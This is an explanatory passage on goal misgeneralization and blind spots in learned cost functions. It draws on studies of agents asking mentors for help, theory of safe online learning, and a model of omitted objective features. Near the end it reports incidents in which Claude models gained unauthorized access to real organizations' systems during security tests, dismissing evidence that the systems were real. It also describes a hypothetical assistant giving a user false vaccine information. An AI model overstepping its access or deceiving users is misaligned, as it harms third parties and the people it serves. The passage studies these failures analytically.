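A less demanding method is to let the agent ask for help whenever it is uncertain, without using feedback from the new environment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on an agent like B in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained the agent in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end. In the test levels, where the coin was somewhere else, the agent could ask a second agent trained on such levels. Each time it asked, the second agent supplied one action.

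Five of the rules for asking used the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions. The agent asked when:

- the probability of its most likely action was low,
- the raw score behind that probability was low,
- the probability of the action it had picked was low,
- the raw score of the action it had picked was low, or
- the probabilities were spread widely over many actions.

Two more rules used an anomaly detector, a program that measures how far an input is from the training data. One detector received the game image, and the other received the agent's *internal representation*, the numbers its network computes from the image before choosing an action. The researchers used the agent's training runs to set each rule's threshold, then compared the rules over 1,000 levels, with the agent asking for help equally often under each rule.

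With each of the seven rules, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help. The five action-based rules did about equally well, and the detector that used the internal representation did better. But with an action-based rule, the agent rarely asked for help when it came to the coin and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended as usual.

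Asking for help at random moments worked better than all five action-based rules and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests occur throughout the level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

To see how much the rules could be improved, the researchers trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. This would be cheating in practice, but both programs did far better than any of the rules. The program that received the images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. It still did very well because coins were often on ledges, but it seems to have found nothing in the representation that indicated the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent had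 not learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. This suggests why the rules asked so late, because an agent can't detect that a coin is misplaced if its network discards the information that there is one.

The same problem could affect A. If glass was the only difference between floors that mattered in the source task, A's network may have learned to discard everything else about floors. A rule based on the network's internal uncertainty would then not respond to acid.

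*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 15 of the 19, programs trained on the test conditions did better with access to the raw observations than with the agent's internal features alone.

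They also found a practical way to choose a rule before deployment, when an engineer can't test the rules with the real expert in the real environment. The engineer can instead test them on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained copy in place of the agent and the fully trained agent in place of the expert. Methods that used this simulated test came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

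Asking for help at random steps worked when the goal was a coin, but it is unlikely to work when the hazard is acid. An agent that has run past a coin may still be able to get it, and every level gives it many chances to ask. If asking helps only at the edge of the acid puddle, a robot that asks on a random 10% of its steps will enter the acid without asking there 90% of the time.

### How rare can questions become?

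A person will tire of answering, so a useful robot should need less help over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent can reach that point without ever causing irreparable harm. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t be the chance that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

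μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor. Its regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's own. Earlier, regret was measured against the best possible policy instead.

The first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case as T increases. This means that in some environments, the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a steady rate.

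The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to choose an action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks a question in at least 90% of the sections, and there it can only guess between two actions. If half its guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake has a 1-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of finishing the run without one is about e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000.

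The second result is positive and needs two main conditions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class simple enough to learn, so that answers in some situations eventually determine the answers in others. Formally, the class needs a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many patterns of answers a class can produce. With a finite VC dimension, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few inputs. The construction with independent sections violates the first condition because its number of sections grows without limit.

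The second condition is *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here π_m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, x′ is another situation, and L is a constant. If x and x′ are close, following the mentor's advice for x′ when in x can add only a little risk.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action and normally follows its prediction. It asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it observed the mentor take the predicted action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving its predictions. The learning makes mistakes rare, and the distance check makes each remaining mistake nearly harmless. As T grows, the agent's total regret and its rate of asking both approach 0.

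A could therefore avoid acid without an estimate of p or any penalty for acid. The first puddle would be very different from every floor A had asked about, so A would ask the mentor, who would send it around the puddle.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. In the paper's example, one of two unlabelled actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has to find out by trying can't guarantee a good result, but a mentor can point to the right action. Under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare.

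However, questions can take a very long time to become rare. The bound on the share of steps with a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps bring the bound down to 10% for n = 2 but only to 53% for n = 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, though a good summary of it may need far fewer.

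The guarantee also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. If clear acid and water look almost the same on A's camera, A may measure a tiny distance between them and apply the mentor's advice about water to the acid. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

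If no mentor is available, the agent can only act or hold back. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show that an agent can still learn if it acts only inside a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. The size of the region depends on how long the agent will run, and the result requires that outcomes change gradually between similar situations. But if every situation is far from familiar, no method can guarantee good results, because an agent that never acts gains nothing even if acting would have been safe, and one that acts even once may suffer an enormous loss.

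### When the person doesn't know either

So far, the mentor has known that acid is harmful. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) doesn't assume that the helper is reliable in every situation. In its driving simulation, the agent has never met ambulances, and the program standing in for a human driver makes mistakes near trucks. The method estimates from past driving where each is likely to go wrong, then gives control to whichever is safer at that moment. It did almost as well as the best possible way of sharing control. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that the method doesn't handle situations in which both have a blind spot, so it wouldn't help if neither the robot nor the mentor recognized acid.

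The theory has the same limit. A mentor who would walk through the puddle would also send A through it, and A's regret relative to that mentor would be 0. Plaut and colleagues therefore argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to use the system.

The value of asking changes accordingly. Suppose the person mistakes a harmful surface for a safe one with probability m, and A always follows the answer. Asking then scores

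9.4 − 0.4p − 19.6pm − q

At p = 0.1, asking scores lower than the four-step detour if m is above about 18%, even if q is 0. If the person never recognizes the hazard, m is 1 and asking scores 7.4 − q, which is q less than crossing without asking. If the person instead admitted that they didn't know, A could take the detour and score 9.0 − q. The person could also test the liquid before A moves, which would increase q but could reveal a hazard that neither of them knew about.

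## Is a blind spot a kind of goal misgeneralization?

Agent A crossed the acid because its cost function had no penalty for it. Agent B drove to the blue door because its policy had learned the wrong destination. Both cases count as goal misgeneralization under some published definitions, but only B's does under others. Whether A's case counts depends on which objective we use to judge it. A competently pursued the wrong goal if we judge it by what its designers wanted, but it acted correctly if we judge it by the objective they gave it. Judging A by the objective it was given seems more useful to an engineer because it identifies the part that needs repair, though the case for judging it by what the designers wanted is better than it may look.

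### The case for yes

Both failures start with training data that don't settle which behaviour is right. B's training fitted "go to the parcel" and "go to the blue door" equally well. A's demonstrations fitted a cost function that penalizes acid and one that doesn't equally well. Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to feedback that is correct but compatible with several goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly attributes "specification gaming" to an incorrect specification, such as a reward that creates the wrong incentives, and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. The experts' routes contained no errors, so A's failure would count as goal misgeneralization, like B's.

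A's behaviour also fits the definitions. Langosco and colleagues require low reward, and A scores −10.6 by the true objective. They also require goal-directed behaviour. Suppose again that there are 100 possible destinations and that a goal-directed robot takes the right step 90% of the time. A's six correct steps to the parcel then have a probability of at least 0.9^6/100, or about 0.0053, compared with (1/4)^6, or about 0.00024, for random movement. The run is at least about 22 times as probable if A has a goal as it is if A moves at random. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task. A arguably is, since it already steers around glass and should need little tuning to steer around acid.

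A neural cost function also generalizes, just as a policy does. It worked in the source building, then received an unfamiliar input and produced a bad value. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines an agent's internal goals broadly enough to include a reward model that it has explicitly learned, along with anything in its network that plays a similar role. If A consults the cost network when it plans a route, that network is part of A's goal, and a wrong value for acid makes the goal wrong. (This argument doesn't work for a lookup table that a programmer filled with zeros, because no learning produced the 0 for acid.)

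### The case for no

Shah and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of objective, following earlier work:

- The **ideal objective** describes the behaviour that the designers have in mind.
- The **design objective** is the one they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function.
- The **revealed objective** is the one that best describes what the system does.

A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, or "outer misalignment". A gap between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralization, or "inner misalignment". If A's design objective is the delivery reward plus the learned cost function, the three robots compare as follows:

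| Robot | Ideal objective in its building | Design objective | Revealed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reach the parcel, avoid glass and acid | Reach the parcel, avoid glass | Reach the parcel, avoid glass |
| B | Reach the parcel, avoid glass | Reach the parcel, avoid glass | Reach the blue door, avoid glass |
| C | Reach the parcel, avoid glass | Reach the parcel, avoid glass | The same, but C lacks the skill to achieve it |

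A did what its design objective asked, so its failure is not goal misgeneralization on this account.

Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of scores. An agent with a misspecified reward does something unintended that still scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on. A's 9.4 was the best available score on its learned objective, whereas B scored poorly, at −1.0, on a correct objective.

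They also discuss a case very close to A's, in which a designer specifies a proxy objective that works in training and fails elsewhere, and they cite the work on inverse reward design, the source of the lava example. They classify this case as reward misspecification, which they treat as a separate problem that can produce similar failures. In the lava example, the reward depends on a trained terrain classifier, whose output for lava is meaningless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise call the accident a negative side effect of a misspecified reward, even though a learned component caused the error. This is a fairly direct precedent against the argument from A's neural cost function.

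### Two stages of learning

The definitions conflict partly because A's training had two stages. One program learned a cost function from demonstrations, and another trained a policy to follow it. The policy did follow it, so the fault came from the first stage. A is a sound policy with a bad specification if we take the cost function as given, but a system that drew the wrong conclusion from good data if we take the demonstrations as given.

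General definitions don't settle which to take as given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines goal misspecification as developers or users giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, and goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. A's policy fits the definition of misspecification, and its cost network fits that of misgeneralization.

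*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that misspecification is often due to under-specification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead associates under-specification with goal misgeneralization. It also allows for both failures at once. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a policy can fail in use even if all the rewards it saw in training were correct. This is true of A as well as B, because the cost function is wrong only about acid, which A never encountered in training.

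Taking the demonstrations as given, we also have to ask what the experts would have done about acid. If they would have gone around it, the learned cost function is missing a rule they would have followed. If they would have driven through it, the demonstrations were a poor guide to what the designers wanted.

Shah and colleagues face the same problem with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. If its training contained mostly innocent questions, the goal of giving informative answers would have fitted the feedback, and the failure would be goal misgeneralization. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave open which description is right. For questions that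 never came up in training, the answer depends on how raters would have judged the responses, and ratings that nobody gave can't have influenced the model.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a forum post, suggests settling such disputes by deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. If one team supplies the delivery robots' cost function and another trains their policies, a failure labeled a "blind spot" is the first team's to fix, and one labeled "goal misgeneralization" is the second's. That is a good practical reason to distinguish the terms, although it doesn't make the broader usage wrong.

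### What the wrong label costs

Suppose that the engineers find A in the acid, diagnose goal misgeneralization and treat A as they would treat B.

They would probably begin by searching the policy for a proxy goal. They would move the parcel away from blue doors, polished tiles and anything else that might have attracted A, and A would fetch it every time. They would inspect the network and find that it represents parcels and glass, as it should. They could spend weeks on this, because the policy has no proxy goal to find. They might even conclude from the good results that the accident was a fluke.

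Next they might train A in 10,000 new buildings, with parcels in every kind of room. This is a sensible fix for B, but A can't learn anything about acid if none of the buildings contains it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to anticipate all the variety that matters, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. The absence of acid is another such feature. A program that generates buildings will eventually put a parcel somewhere new, but it won't produce a spill unless someone has made it able to generate spills.

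The wrong label can also make good test results look more reassuring than they are. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30% chance that B is heading for the blue door. They move the parcel to a spot that a robot heading for the door would reach 5% of the time and a robot heading for the parcel would reach 95% of the time. If B reaches the parcel, the probability that it is heading for the door falls from 30% to about 2%.

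Now suppose they think there is a 30% chance that A's cost function ignores acid. A should avoid glass equally well whether or not its cost function ignores acid, so 100 successful tests with glass leave their estimate at 30%. The tests would be informative only if the cost function's treatment of glass were correlated with its treatment of acid, for instance because the network penalizes everything shiny.

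The opposite mistake wastes effort too. If the engineers treat B's failure as a blind spot, they may add penalties to a cost function that was already correct, while B keeps heading for the door.

The broader label does have one practical advantage, because it draws attention to a remedy that suits both failures. Shah and colleagues suggest representing all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to people where those functions disagree. For A, the functions would disagree about acid, and for B they would disagree when the parcel is away from the door. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that acts only when every function agrees can be too cautious, and that averaging the functions makes the result depend heavily on how plausible each one seemed beforehand.

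### Does A meet hazards only by accident?

One might also separate the two failures by how much harm they can do, since Langosco and colleagues warn that a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence. When acid lies on the best route, A crosses it on nearly every trip, even though A isn't attracted to acid and its encounters with it may look like accidents.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why an omission can have systematic effects. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them. The features compete for limited resources, so the robot can't increase all of them indefinitely. The first theorem states that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there.

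The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot settled on a state where an omitted feature was still above its minimum. It could then reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts toward its score. This would raise the score, so the robot wouldn't have settled on that state.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Here is one possible course of events, assuming that no feature can fall below 0:

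| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because revenue and engagement quality start low. After the midway point, each further gain in the system's score does more harm, by reducing diversity and well-being, than good. Designers who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

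For A, the condition of its wheels is an omitted feature and time is the scarce resource. A gives up its wheels to save 0.4 points of travel time, and would do the same to save 0.01. If the acid were in a far corner, crossing it would save no time, so A would have no reason to go there. The theorem's assumption would not hold, because keeping the wheels intact would not slow the delivery. Chance may determine whether a spill lies on A's best route, but when one does, A crosses it because doing so saves time.

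Sometimes a robot's reward, rather than chance, leads it to the hazard. If people avoid a corridor because there is acid in it, the corridor will be emptier than the others, and a robot that gets more reward for arriving quickly may prefer it for that reason.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, suppose that keeping the person's utility above any given level limits how far every feature can rise or fall, and that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Then optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to that level or below. A's damage is limited to 20 points per crossing, so the theorem doesn't imply unlimited harm from one delivery robot.

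Langosco and colleagues cite this work to support their warning about wrong goals. But its robot correctly optimizes the incomplete objective a person gave it, so the case resembles A more than B. The potential for severe harm is therefore a poor reason to separate the two failures.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument about far more capable systems. A humanoid robot running an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot maximizing a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world to suit that reward. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes very competently. The result applies to objectives learned from human feedback as well as handwritten ones. Designers would have to supply an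 impractically large amount of information about what they want to make such an objective safe.

They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. This is consistent with A's case, where a less accurate planner took the acid route less often. However, their agent knows its environment and can choose from a vast range of strategies, while A chooses between two corridors.

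### Cases near the line

When the label is unclear, it can help to ask whether more practice in the new setting would fix the behaviour if the objective stayed the same. It should for B and C, but not for A.

Suppose all the broken glass in the source building was green, and the cost function learned to penalize green things instead of glass. In the target building, the robot drives over clear glass and goes around a green carpet. More practice with the same cost function wouldn't help, so the fault is in the objective, as with A. But the source task did contain glass, and the network generalized wrongly from it, much as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour instead of shape. Demonstrations with glass of several colours should correct the error, without anyone having to discover a new kind of hazard. "Misgeneralized cost function" seems the best description. The example also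 shows that where the fault lies and how it arose are separate questions.

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is another mixed case, of a different kind. Trinh and colleagues concluded that their version of the agent had never learned to represent the coin, so the policy lacked information about it, somewhat as A's cost function lacks information about acid. But the reward was correct, and practice with coins in new places would give the agent a reason to learn what a coin looks like, so the objective has no blind spot here. The failure is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it could be a capability failure if learning to recognize coins took nearly as long as training from scratch.

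A new hazard can also expose a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic begins, she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead by giving her false information about vaccines. The virus was absent from training, but the assistant knows what she wants and still pursues restaurant bookings, so this is goal misgeneralization. An assistant that proposed a restaurant because it didn't know about the virus, and then arranged the call when she asked, would be closer to A.

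Robot models that start from a pretrained vision-language model are harder to classify. Such a model may be able to identify a power socket as dangerous and still push an object into one when told to. Chen and colleagues attribute the hazardous behaviour in their tests to unsafe generalization. The demonstrations used for tuning contained no unsafe instructions, which suggests a blind spot. However, the same demonstrations were consistent with both "carry out every instruction" and "carry out harmless instructions", so goal misgeneralization is also a plausible description. Engineers could check whether the model can identify the hazard by asking it just before it acts. If it can but acts anyway, training it to use that information when choosing actions may help more than adding another warning label to the training data.

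Real incidents can be just as hard to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude language models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. On that reading, the models resembled A, which treats acid as harmless because acid is harmless under its objective.

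After further investigation, the company changed its view and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing the task. By biased reasoning, it means that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed one model's run with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered that company.

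"Blind spot" is a poor fit for these incidents because the models had evidence of the hazard. A separate proxy goal doesn't fit well either, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Describing the learned goal as "complete the exercise even if it causes harm" would bring the incidents closer to goal misgeneralization, but that is an interpretation of the behaviour that the investigation did not establish. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. An agent's statement that it saw no danger is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot until someone makes the danger plain and checks whether the agent stops.
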